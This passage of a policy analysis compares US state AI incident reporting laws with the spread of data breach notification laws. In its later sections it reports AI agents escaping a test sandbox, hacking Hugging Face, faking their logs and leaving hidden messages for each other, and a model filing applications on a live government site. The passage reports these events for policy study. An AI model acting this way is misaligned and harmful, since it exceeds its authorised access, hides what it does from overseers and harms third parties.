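The amendment strengthened some parts of the duty. It halved the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe and extended reporting to frontier developers that had spent less than $100 million on computing. It also dropped the separate rule for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's output. More companies may have to report, but they will report fewer kinds of events. That was a poor trade for learning about danger early, because the companies most likely to have a serious near miss were already covered in June.

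New York's legislature kept the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard from its own bill. In its statement after the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the State Senate presented both, along with the new office, as protections beyond California's. The office can make rules and will collect fees from developers to cover its costs. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions of the companies and models covered, which the legislature would then have to enact. Illinois's agency can use an annual report to recommend changes.

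### Where the reports go

New York and Illinois require the same information as California, so a developer could write one report and send it to four recipients, including Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general.

In Illinois, reports go to the attorney general, the only official who can sue over a late or missing one, so the enforcer reads them from the start. In New York, the office that receives reports must consider forwarding them to the attorney general but is not required to, and SB 53 does not make Cal OES forward them. If Wei and Heim are right about the effect of expecting a fine, developers may be less candid with Illinois.

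Officials in all three states may share the confidential reports within government. California and Illinois tell officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before sharing them, while New York leaves this to its office's discretion. Officials have no duty to review reports that the public submits through portals such as the one at Cal OES.

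The public is due to get yearly summaries with the details anonymised and combined. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* confirms that the state's first summary is due on 1 January 2027. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. There are so few frontier developers that describing one incident in detail could identify the company, and officials may publish little more than a count to avoid that.

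Large developers must also send the state a summary, about every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. In California, a developer may set a different reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change. These summaries may reveal problems that don't meet the definition of an incident, such as a model that repeatedly tests the limits of its permissions.

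The maximum fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies that face them. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, and less for larger companies. Fear that an employee will speak up may do more than the fines to make a company report. SB 53 protects staff who disclose violations or serious dangers to the attorney general, and Illinois's act amends the state's whistleblower law for the same purpose. The amended RAISE Act has no such protection.

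Unlike California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register with the state. Each developer must file a statement that identifies its owners and names people the state can contact, and it may not operate a frontier model in the state without this statement. Officials can use the register to see which companies ought to be reporting, so they can at least notice when one never does.

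### Illinois's outside audits

Illinois's main addition is an independent audit. Each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy of it and a summary of the findings.

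The audits test compliance with Section 10 of the act, which covers safety frameworks, the transparency reports that accompany new models, and the quarterly summaries. They do not directly check incident reports, which are required by Section 15. An auditor could still check incident reporting indirectly, because a developer must describe in its safety framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and must follow that framework. For example, if a developer commits in its framework to having a committee review every disabled monitor within a day, the auditor can ask for the committee's records.

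Another part of the act suggests that legislators expected the audits to cover incident reporting. A developer can comply with Illinois's law by following a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires outside audits of "critical safety incident reporting" that are at least as strict as the state's own. Read literally, the act would require a federal rule to include an audit that the act itself does not clearly require. The legislature could fix this with a short amendment before the first audits begin.

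### Bills in other states

No state besides California, New York and Illinois had passed a comparable law by autumn 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares only those three. Several other legislatures have considered frontier AI bills, but such bills do not always require incident reporting.

Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced Michigan's House Bill 4668 on 24 June 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) describes its main requirements as safety plans, whistleblower protection and outside auditors. The Carnegie Endowment noted that it did not require incident reports. Massachusetts's S. 2630 does, because it reproduces California's text, according to *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Both legislatures' two-year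 terms end around the turn of 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills if they haven't passed by then.

The spring 2026 edition of the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* puts bills from five more states in the same category:

- Nebraska, LB 1083
- Tennessee, HB 1898
- Utah, HB 286
- Vermont, HB 341
- Virginia, HB 713 and its companion SB 365

The regular sessions in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah had ended by May 2026, so their bills have almost certainly failed. Judging by the American Enterprise Institute's comparison, Vermont and Virginia had not enacted theirs by October either. IAPP found that most of these bills, unlike Massachusetts's, added their own provisions to the model.

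In Illinois, SB 3312 competed with SB 315. It was also called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and would also have sent incident reports to the emergency management agency. The Senate sent SB 3312 back to committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* page, and SB 315 became law six weeks later. Anyone counting bills by title would therefore record a failure and a success for the same policy.

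California is considering further laws. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI are co-sponsoring (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act*, 2026). The same day, Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that it would set transparency requirements for frontier developers and limit the computing resources that organisations can use. The legislature takes up both bills in January 2027, when the New York and Illinois duties begin.

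## Copying or learning: why states adopted

The three AI incident reporting laws define the reportable event in nearly the same words, and California's breach notification law was the model for many other states' breach notification laws. If legislators chose those texts because of evidence that they worked, later states should have corrected the flaws in the first law. If they only copied, the flaws would have spread too, and the number of states with a law would be little evidence of its merits.

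### What each route predicts

Learning, emulation, competition and coercion should leave different traces in the record.

| Route | Timing of adoptions | Text | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | After evidence of results appears | Keeps what worked and rewrites what did not | Follow evaluations |
| Emulation | Soon after a prominent state acts | Close copy, including untested provisions | Few, or in step with the state that was copied |
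| Competition | Clustered among states that share an industry | Matched if a common standard helps everyone, weaker if states want to attract companies | Made together, or weakened in turn |
| Coercion | Just before a federal deadline | Matches the federal minimum | Follow the federal rule |

None of these traces is conclusive. A legislature with good evidence for a law might copy it word for word, because the evidence is about that wording. Legislators can also learn different things from another state: that a problem is serious, that a bill can pass without hurting its sponsors, or that the law achieved its purpose. Only the last is learning from the law's effects.

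The second kind of lesson, that a bill can pass, is probably the most common. In 1969 the political scientist Jack Walker studied 88 laws that had each spread to at least 20 states. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti summarise his argument in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*. Legislators are wary of a new kind of law, but their caution fades once they can point to other states that have one. Eventually people see the law as something every state ought to have, and even weak demands for it become hard to resist. The law can then spread without anyone checking whether it works.

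### The event history model

Researchers usually test these explanations with event history analysis, which Berry and Berry introduced to the field in 1990 in a study of state lotteries. The data have one row per state per year, with a 1 if the state adopted the policy that year and a 0 if it did not. The rows begin in the year of the first adoption, and a state drops out once it has adopted. A dataset for breach notification laws would have 290 rows, 50 of them with a 1.

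The model then estimates the probability p that a state without the law passes one in a given year:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b₁N + b₂D + b₃W + b₄S + ct

- N is the share of neighbouring states that already have the law.
- D is the ideological distance between the state and the earlier adopters.
- W is the state's wealth, usually income per head.
- S is 1 if a shock, such as a national scandal, has happened and 0 if it has not.
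- t is the number of years since the first adoption.

The logistic function in the first part of the formula keeps p between 0 and 1. The researcher estimates a, c and the four b's by finding the values that make the observed 1s and 0s most likely. Real studies add more factors, such as the population, divided government, legislative professionalism and congressional attention to the subject that Mallinson and Jansa include.

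Mallinson and Jansa estimate b₁ at about 3 for lotteries. At that value, if a state has a 5 percent chance of adopting a lottery this year when none of its neighbours has one, lotteries in half the neighbouring states would multiply its odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5, and raise the chance to 19 percent. If all its neighbours had lotteries, the chance would be 51 percent.

A large b₁ shows that neighbours matter, but not why. Mallinson and Jansa note that researchers have used the same variable to measure learning, competition, or several routes at once. Researchers can improve on this by studying pairs of states and recording a 1 whenever state B's policy moves toward state A's. They can then test whether B moves more readily toward policies that succeeded. Mitchell, in *Examining the Policy Learning Dynamics of Atypical Policies*, uses state laws that stop cities from banning particular dog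 breeds to test the theory that states look to their neighbours only when certain conditions hold at home. In the formula, that means multiplying N by the home condition.

### Why three adoptions are too few

Mallinson and Jansa tested how much the results depend on when a study is done. For each of 83 policies that at least 42 states had adopted, they estimated the model repeatedly, adding another year of adoptions each time. They started at about five adopters because, with fewer, the estimates varied enormously and some regressions failed when a single factor perfectly separated adopters from non-adopters.

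The estimated effect of neighbours' laws moved substantially until about 20 states had adopted, and sometimes changed sign. Statistical significance fluctuated for longer. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during criminal proceedings, the neighbour effect was insignificant at 30 adopters, became significant, was insignificant again at 40, and ended up significant at 48. For anti-hazing laws, ideology was significant only when between 16 and 19 states had adopted. The neighbour effect was significant at some point for only 22 of the 83 policies. Using a Cox proportional hazards model instead gave very similar results.

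Only three states have adopted AI incident reporting laws, fewer than the number at which that exercise starts. The three also show perfect separation, because California, New York and Illinois all had a Democratic governor and legislature when they acted. If a researcher added party control to the formula, its estimated effect would grow without limit, implying that no other kind of state could pass such a law. The same calculation for breach notification laws at the end of 2004 would have given the same answer, since Democrats also controlled California's government in 2002. By the end of 2005, six states under full Republican control had passed breach notification laws.

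Mallinson and Jansa name AI policy as a case worth studying throughout its spread, provided that researchers do not present findings about the first few states as findings about all states.

### Did neighbours or need drive the breach laws?

Nobody appears to have published a full event history study of breach notification laws that includes neighbours, ideology and a shock in one model. The adoption dates do allow a rough test of neighbours' influence. At the start of 2005, only Arizona, Nevada and Oregon bordered a state with a law. Of those three, only Nevada passed a law that year, compared with 21 of the 46 other states without a law.

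The test for 2006 is a little better, because by then 23 states had laws. For 11 of the 27 states without laws, at least half of their neighbours had them (counting states that meet only at a corner as neighbours), and three of those 11 (27 percent) adopted laws that year. Another 14 had a smaller share of neighbours with laws, and seven of them (50 percent) adopted laws. The other two, Alaska and Hawaii, border no other state. If neighbours had mattered as much as they did for lotteries, roughly 75 percent of the first group would have adopted laws. The groups are small and the comparison controls for nothing, but it gives no sign that the laws spread across state borders.

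A scandal that reached every legislature at once would produce this pattern. Event history analysis could not easily confirm this explanation, because S would be the same for every state in 2005, and the model could not separate ChoicePoint's effect from that of anything else that changed that year. A researcher would need a measure that differed between states, such as the share of residents whose files the thieves had bought.

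Another possibility is that each state acted when its own identity theft problem became bad enough, in which case there was no diffusion. Romanosky and colleagues tested this because their method for estimating the laws' effects would fail if states with more identity theft had adopted sooner. They fitted a Cox model to adoptions up to 2009 and found no statistical evidence that identity theft affected a state's chance of adopting. For example, Arizona, Nevada and Texas had the highest rates of reported identity theft, and Iowa, Vermont and North Dakota had the lowest, but Nevada, Texas and North Dakota passed laws in 2005, and Arizona and Vermont did so in 2006.

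Their null result isn't conclusive. States that adopted in 2005 reported slightly more identity theft than the others, and the five states without a law in 2009 reported the least, though the differences were too small to be significant. The data also cover only victims who complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Still, local need looks like a weak explanation for the order in which states acted. Chance in the legislative process also affected that order, since some bills went from filing to signature in under a month and others took almost two years.

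### What legislators could have known about breach laws

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti first presented their estimates in 2008, when at least 38 states already had a law. In a later version, with data through 2009, they wrote that to their knowledge nobody else had tried to measure whether the laws reduced identity theft. The 22 legislatures that acted in 2005 therefore cannot have learned that the law prevented identity theft. At best they had expert opinion. Congress held at least four hearings in 2005 that discussed breach notification, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission made the sensible but untested argument to senators that prompt notice could help consumers limit the damage.

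One could reply that the ChoicePoint case was itself evidence that California's law worked, at least in forcing disclosure. Legislators in other states could see that the law had exposed a fraud the company might otherwise have kept quiet.

The strength of this reply depends on what states wanted the law to do. Romanosky and colleagues identify two rationales, "right to know" and "sunlight as a disinfectant". If the aim was to honor people's right to know that someone had taken their data, ChoicePoint was direct evidence that a statute could do that. But Hawaii's legislature wrote that the purpose of its act was to alleviate "the growing plague of identity theft", and Montana's described its own as an act to prevent identity theft. For a letter to serve that purpose, the recipient has to freeze their credit or watch their accounts, or companies have to improve their security to avoid sending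 more letters, and then thieves have to succeed less often. ChoicePoint provided no evidence about any of those steps.

It was also a single case, and legislators heard about it because it was spectacular. They would not have heard of a California company that ignored the law, or of letters that people threw away. Georgia's and Maine's first laws covered only data brokers, which suggests that some legislators drew a lesson only about that kind of company. Overall, adoption in 2005 looks like emulation prompted by one vivid piece of evidence that the mechanism worked. That makes it more than pure imitation, but legislators had no evidence about the outcome that most of them cared about.

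The last adopters had a better opportunity to learn, because estimates available by 2008 showed a modest fall in identity theft. Yet the average yearly adoption rate fell by more than half after 2008, when it should have risen if legislatures had been waiting for evidence. The remaining states were probably the most reluctant, so the slowdown doesn't prove that they ignored the research, but it doesn't support the idea that they were waiting for it. The laws' effects were also still unsettled when the last states adopted. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in breaches, and Kesari (2024) found that effects depend on a law's provisions.

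### Did later texts improve?

Later laws differed from early ones, which could be a sign of learning. *Red, blue & purple data breach laws* (Hamilton, 2025) compares the provisions of the two groups. The late group of seven appears to include Florida, which replaced its 2005 law in 2014. The last column of the table below counts only the six states that had no law before 2009, using the details Hamilton lists for each state.

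| Provision in the state's first law | 2002–2008 (Hamilton) | 2009–2018 (Hamilton) | The six true latecomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline of a set number of days | 2 of 43 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| Covers health data | 1 of 43 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| Covers biometric data, such as fingerprints | 3 of 43 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 6 |

Late states wrote broader and stricter laws, but the early states were also changing theirs. Twelve states added a fixed deadline by amendment, and eight of the early adopters added biometric data. A state that copied the typical law in 2018 would have ended up with a stricter law than a state that copied it in 2005, even without studying any results. So the difference between early and late laws is as consistent with copying an updated model as with learning.

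The amendments are closer to learning, though mostly about threats rather than about whether notices work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that California amended its breach law several times to cover more kinds of information, in response to evidence of new threats. To learn whether a deadline was worth having, legislators would also have needed evidence about the notices, such as whether people who received them within 45 days lost less money.

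States adopted California's basic idea but did not copy its law word for word. Vaaler and Greenwood's summary of the statutes lists 30 of the 49 other states as having an exception for breaches that cause no harm, and California as having none. States may have added some of these exceptions later, by amendment. Business groups had asked for them in Alaska, and no study showed that they improved the law, so the exceptions more likely came from local bargaining than from evidence.

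### New York, Illinois and California's text

AI incident reporting laws spread too quickly for states to have learned from results. When New York's governor proposed adopting the text of California's SB 53 in late 2025, no developer had yet had to report anything under it. New York's amendment and Illinois's law both followed within about six months of California's reporting duty taking effect. The reports were confidential and no public summary had been published, so neither legislature could have known how many reports had been filed or whether they were useful.

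New York is the clearer case of emulation. Its legislature had already passed its own definition of an incident, which covered more near misses than California's. The amendment replaced it with California's before anyone had reported an incident under it, so the state could not have learned from experience that its own version worked poorly. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* describes the change as a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", the pull of California's rules on other states.

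Competition between states also explains some of the copying. A developer that reports to several states saves effort if they all ask about the same events, so a governor worried about driving companies away has a reason to match other states' requirements. Copied text alone doesn't show whether a state was competing or imitating. But New York's legislators kept the provisions of their bill that they cared about most, including the 72-hour deadline, which looks more like bargaining than simple imitation.

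Carson (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that Illinois modelled its law on California's and New York's. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, which would make their shared rules a national standard in practice. This gives states a reason to match each other's laws even if no one knows whether they work.

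At the signing, the sponsors cited evidence of AI's dangers. Representative Daniel Didech mentioned an AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a municipal water utility that used AI. He also argued that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards. None of this shows whether a critical safety incident report would have prevented either attack, or whether California's definition of such an incident would have covered them.

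The idea of annual audits in Illinois predates the first two laws, so it probably did not come from legislators seeing under those laws that companies' own reports could not be trusted. The California Report noted in June 2025, before either law existed, that policymakers in Illinois and New York were considering bills with annual outside audits. Illinois's legislators kept the audits over the objections of TechNet, a technology industry group, which complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about compliance. The first audits, in 2028, will produce some evidence on that complaint.

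### Evidence from other industries

California's legislators had no earlier AI law to study, but they had a review of how incident reporting had worked in other fields. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked three experts to help the state develop a better approach. They released a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report in June, three months before he signed SB 53. The report took no position on any bill, but it devoted a chapter to reporting systems in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity.

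The chapter draws practical lessons from them:

- Reporting can prevent expensive accidents and recalls, and companies bear a cost only when something goes wrong.
- Even mandatory systems miss a lot. The report cites evidence of low compliance with the duty to report bad reactions to vaccines, and suggests legal protection for those who report. Aviation already offers limited immunity from enforcement.
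- Somebody has to read the reports. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, expects to spend billions of dollars over ten years on running its mandatory system.
- Definitions that are too broad bury useful reports among trivial ones. The authors recommend starting with a narrow set of harms and revising it frequently in response to the reports received.
- Companies should have to report, while users should be able to if they wish.

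SB 53 matches much of this advice. It defines incidents narrowly, requires developers to report them, and allows members of the public to do so. But the California Report also suggested giving agencies enough authority to widen the criteria. Under SB 53, only the legislature can change what counts as an incident, so a definition that proves too narrow cannot be corrected quickly. New York's office is closer to the advice because it can make rules.

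This is the best case for learning in either field, because legislators had evidence, though indirect, about how reporting duties worked elsewhere before they wrote their own. Pilots report near misses when they are protected from punishment, which is useful for deciding how to treat people who report but is little help in predicting whether a company will admit that its model deceived it. A close match between the report and the statute also does not prove that the report shaped the statute, since the report drew on proposals already in circulation.

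Legislators in all three states could also have used the research on breach notification laws, which by 2025 covered two decades and every state. Its findings were mixed on whether disclosure changes what companies do, and it suggested that a law's effects depend on its provisions. The California Report's chapter on incident reporting mentions California's breach law in one footnote, as an example of a statute that legislators kept up to date.

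States that act in 2027 will have slightly more evidence. California's first summary may give little more than a count, and a low count could mean that few incidents happened, that the definition missed them, or that companies did not report them. Reports on the same incident would be more informative. From January, a developer may have to report the same incident to Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. If officials in the two states compared their reports, they could see what the extra 12 days add and whether the early report was good enough to act on.

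## Which early definitions and thresholds last

Most states copied four choices from SB 1386, California's 2002 breach notification law. The law defined personal information as a name combined with one of a few listed numbers, covered only computerised data, exempted encrypted data, and required notice "without unreasonable delay" instead of within a set number of days. States have since changed all four choices, some far more than others, and the pattern gives some idea of which parts of the AI incident reporting laws will last.

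| SB 1386 (2002) | How many states copied it | What changed later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information is a name plus a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or a financial account number with its access code | Nearly all. Of 43 states that acted by 2008, one covered health data from the start and three covered biometric data | California added health data in 2007, online logins in 2013, biometric data in 2019 and genetic data in 2021 |
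| Only computerised data | About forty | Washington extended its law to paper records in 2015, but California never has |
| Encrypted data is exempt | Nearly all | In 2016 California ended the exemption for thefts that include the key |
| Notice "without unreasonable delay" | 41 of the 43 set no number of days | Twelve states added a number by amendment, and California set 30 days in 2025 |

The counts out of 43 come from Hamilton's comparison of the statutes, which appears to leave out Florida's 2005 law.

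### Lists grew, but the trigger hardly moved

The list of covered data was the easiest part to change. California's original list contained the numbers thieves needed in 2002 to open an account in someone's name or empty an existing one. The legislature added medical and health insurance information in 2007, a username or email address together with its password in 2013, biometric data such as fingerprints in 2019, and genetic data in 2021. Other states extended their lists at different speeds. Illinois added health data, biometric data and logins in a single act in 2016. New York added biometric data and logins in 2019 but did not add health data until December 2024, seventeen years after California.

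A legislature can add a type of data to a list without reopening the rest of the law, including the definition of a breach. A company that already notifies people about stolen Social Security numbers can use the same procedure for fingerprints. But lists lag behind what thieves steal. Californians had no right to notice of a stolen password until 2014, when many people had been keeping their correspondence and photographs in online accounts for a decade.

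The trigger for notification is still roughly the one California wrote in 2002: an unauthorised person acquires listed data that an organisation holds. Some states, including Florida in 2014 and New York in 2019, extended their laws to unauthorised access, so a company may have to notify people even if it can't show that the intruder copied anything. California's 2013 amendment made a breached login reportable even without the person's name. But no state replaced the basic structure with, for example, a duty to report any serious misuse of personal data.

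That structure left some large exposures outside the law. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. Facebook said this was not a data breach, because the app's developer had collected the data through channels then open to developers generally. Profile details and "likes" were not on the states' lists either.

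The states have disagreed from early on about whether a company must notify people when harm is unlikely. Most now excuse the company, but California has gone more than twenty years without such an exception.

The encryption exemption proved durable. Tennessee's legislature deleted the word "unencrypted" from its law in 2016, which many lawyers read as ending the exemption, and restored the word a year later. States differed on how to define encryption, which SB 1386 had left undefined. Massachusetts's 2007 law required a process of at least 128 bits, as did Rhode Island's 2015 law. California's 2015 definition instead covered data that a generally accepted security method has made unreadable to outsiders. That wording needs less updating, though the 128-bit minimum remains adequate because trying every possible key of that length is still impractical.

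The cost thresholds have changed least. SB 1386 let a company replace individual letters with emails, a website notice and an announcement to the news media if letters would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people. California still uses both numbers, as do New York, Texas, Illinois and Florida. Adjusted for inflation, $250,000 would be about $450,000 in 2025. Louisiana changed its thresholds to $100,000 and 100,000 people in 2018.

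California kept its "without unreasonable delay" deadline for 23 years, although Florida, Ohio and Wisconsin had set a limit of 45 days in their first laws. Newsom signed SB 446 on 3 October 2025, four days after SB 53, and since January 2026 it has required companies to notify Californians within 30 days of discovering a breach. They may take longer if the police ask them to, or if they need time to work out the scope of the breach and restore their systems. The second exception keeps much of the old flexibility, because working out whose data an intruder took is often the slowest part.

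If AI laws follow the same course as breach notification laws, legislators will add new kinds of incident to the definition fairly readily but rarely change what makes an event reportable. The first serious test of the definition came six months after SB 53 took effect.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could hack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the researchers had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. They had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

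The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, describes how the agents escaped their sandbox. They found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy that connected it to the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then chained several vulnerabilities together, obtained credentials, took over outside computing resources and entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, but between 9 and 13 July they carried out about 17,600 hacking actions.

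Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, and OpenAI identified its models five days later. Other companies then found similar cases. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, after a misconfigured test environment left the models connected to the internet.

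### The event against California's definition

Three of the four clauses in California's definition of a critical safety incident clearly do not fit the Hugging Face incident. The clauses on model weights and loss of control require that someone be hurt, and nobody was, so they don't apply even if OpenAI had lost control of the agents. The catastrophe clause lists autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among its dangerous conduct, but the harm to Hugging Face was far below the scale it requires.

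The remaining clause, on deception, covers an event only if it meets several conditions at once. The arguments on each side draw mainly on Arnold and Llerena's analysis.

| Condition | Reasons to think the event met it | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, and a later investigation found that they had faked parts of their activity logs | They may simply have used every available means to solve the task |
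| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | They broke out of the sandbox | Their goal was the answers, and escaping was a means to it |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured hacking on set tasks in a closed environment | OpenAI had switched off safeguards in order to see how far the models could go |
| The manner showed materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents planned and carried out a real attack over several days without instructions | Damage was limited, and most gains in capability raise the risk somewhat |

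Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to satisfy. SB 53 gives no baseline for "materially increased", so a developer can judge the event against its own prior beliefs about its models. A company that already believed its agents could carry out such an attack could argue that it learned nothing new about the risk. The more dangerous a developer already thinks its models are, the fewer incidents it would have to report, which is surely the opposite of what the legislature wanted.

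The two lawyers also object that a developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or raised the risk to the public until someone has investigated it. The duty to report therefore depends on facts that officials would ask about only after receiving a report. A harm exception in a breach notification law creates a similar problem, although a company judging a data theft can at least draw on experience of how thieves use Social Security numbers.

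California officials decided that the intrusion did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at the legislature's hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A Cal OES spokesperson told the site that the legislature had not meant companies to report every hack linked to an AI developer. KQED, a radio station, had reached the same view of the law in July in its report *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

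Snow gave the state's answer before some of the most relevant evidence came out. In July, as Arnold and Llerena noted, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found, according to Mission Local, that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 had joined the attack. Faking logs is a fairly clear case of deception aimed at monitoring, so the findings strengthened the argument that the deception clause applied. The catastrophic risk condition would still have been open to dispute.

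OpenAI limited that investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and the researchers agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. A formal report under SB 53 would have needed only a date, a short description and a few other details, so it would have revealed much less than the voluntary investigation did. Changing only the reporting trigger would not have given officials an account of what OpenAI knew in May.

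The deception clause is also easy to overlook. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing summarises SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. This summary omits the deception clause, the only one that could have applied to the event the hearing was about.

### Proposals to amend SB 53

A month after disclosing the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to change SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, calls it the first major AI lab to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards".

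OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident covered conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion fits this description almost exactly. The word "could" may also bring in some failed attempts. But the definition requires a third party, so a model that disabled its own developer's monitoring would not count, however worrying. California extended its breach law in much the same way, by adding the kind of data that thieves had most recently been stealing.

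State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. That is plausible, because its list of reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. New York's legislature used almost the same words in its June 2025 bill. But SB 1047 also required the event to demonstrably increase the risk of mass harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that condition as well. SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and a way to shut a model down might have made more difference than its reporting rule.

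In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November the state released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Neither step could change the definition of a critical safety incident, because only the legislature can rewrite it.

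The ASSURE Act (AB 1), which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would do that. Her summary describes the main changes to the reporting duty:

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | Harm, or deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Also loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
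| Lives at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Line for a "large" developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |

The bill would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers and let Cal OES issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about one. These orders could help with the problem the METR investigation exposed, because officials would no longer depend on a company's willingness to answer.

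The spending threshold deserves more attention than the shorter deadlines. A start-up can raise billions and train powerful models before it has much revenue, and under SB 53 the attorney general could not fine it for hiding an incident. New York's original bill also used a spending threshold.

In *RTFB*, a review of the California bills, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports AB 1 and expects it to pass in similar form once its technical problems are fixed. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of the bill, which helps its chances. AB 1 may look moderate next to the more drastic bills introduced the same day, including one that would limit the computing power companies can use for AI research and another that would impose a moratorium.

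AB 1 arrived just over fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, whereas California took five years to first expand the data covered by its breach law. The AI definition has come under pressure much earlier, mostly because of one dramatic event. If AB 1 passes, New York and Illinois will still have the old text, and developers will face two definitions instead of one. Companies that wanted matching laws would then have a reason to ask the other two states to follow California again. They could also ask California to wait, which might be easier.

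### A federal definition of losing control

Three federal agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published a much broader definition in October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The guidance uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI. An SI control incident occurs when agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

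The guidance also defines a control near miss, an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The only similar category in California's law is its deception clause.

In a footnote, the agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as at Hugging Face, but an agent could also make unauthorised payments or operate machinery without hacking anything. "Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. Those actions can be just as harmful, but they result from someone misusing the agent, whereas in a control incident the agent goes beyond its instructions without anyone's help.

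The table applies California's law, OpenAI's August proposal and the federal definition to six events. In the visa case, which is real, a Claude model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form but found the live State Department site and submitted 20 incomplete applications there, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The last four events are hypothetical.

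| Event | California's law | OpenAI's proposal | Federal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a test and hack Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Control incident |
| A model files visa applications on a live government site during a test | No | Probably not, because no confidential data was at risk | Probably a control incident |
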